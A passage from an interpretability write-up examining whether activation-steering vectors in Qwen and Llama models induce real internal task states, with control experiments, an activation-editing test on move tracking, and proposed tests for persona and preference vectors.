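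The model may still have a natural task state, even though the single replacement had almost no effect. After the chosen layer, the last token could still attend to the shuffled examples, and the relevant state may be spread over several tokens or form later. In this comparison, Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, and chose them because steering worked well there.

Another control showed that the effect in Qwen wasn't specific to the right vector. Three other vectors of the same length, including one for another task, had effects of 61 to 67%, compared with 54% for the right one. A random vector had an effect of 17.5%, so the effect would have looked specific if that had been the only comparison. In Llama, none of the comparison vectors had an effect above 9%.

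The researchers then tested whether steering starts a state that can sustain itself. They added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If steering had started such a state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. When they subtracted the vector soon after adding it, its specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where other vectors of the same size also began to change the answer.

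In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues found better evidence of a state. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. One part of the position depended on the order of the moves. They reversed this part in the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model then calculated the next position from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which wouldn't happen with a vector that only favoured one answer.

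Shih and colleagues didn't test persona or preference vectors, but researchers could apply similar tests to both. For the Assistant Axis, they could measure how far the projection falls when a model drifts without steering, then steer the model by the same amount. Its answers to many different questions should then change as they do in unsteered drift.

To steer preferences, Gilg and colleagues added a vector 6% as long as the activation. That seems small, but the natural difference in activations between a liked and a disliked task may be even smaller. A researcher could add just enough of the vector to raise a task's predicted utility from 1 to 2, then offer the model a choice between that task and each of three others, with utilities of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If the vector changes the preference itself, the choice against the 1.5 task should change most. If all three choices shift equally,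 the vector may only be making the model more likely to pick the steered task, whatever the alternative.
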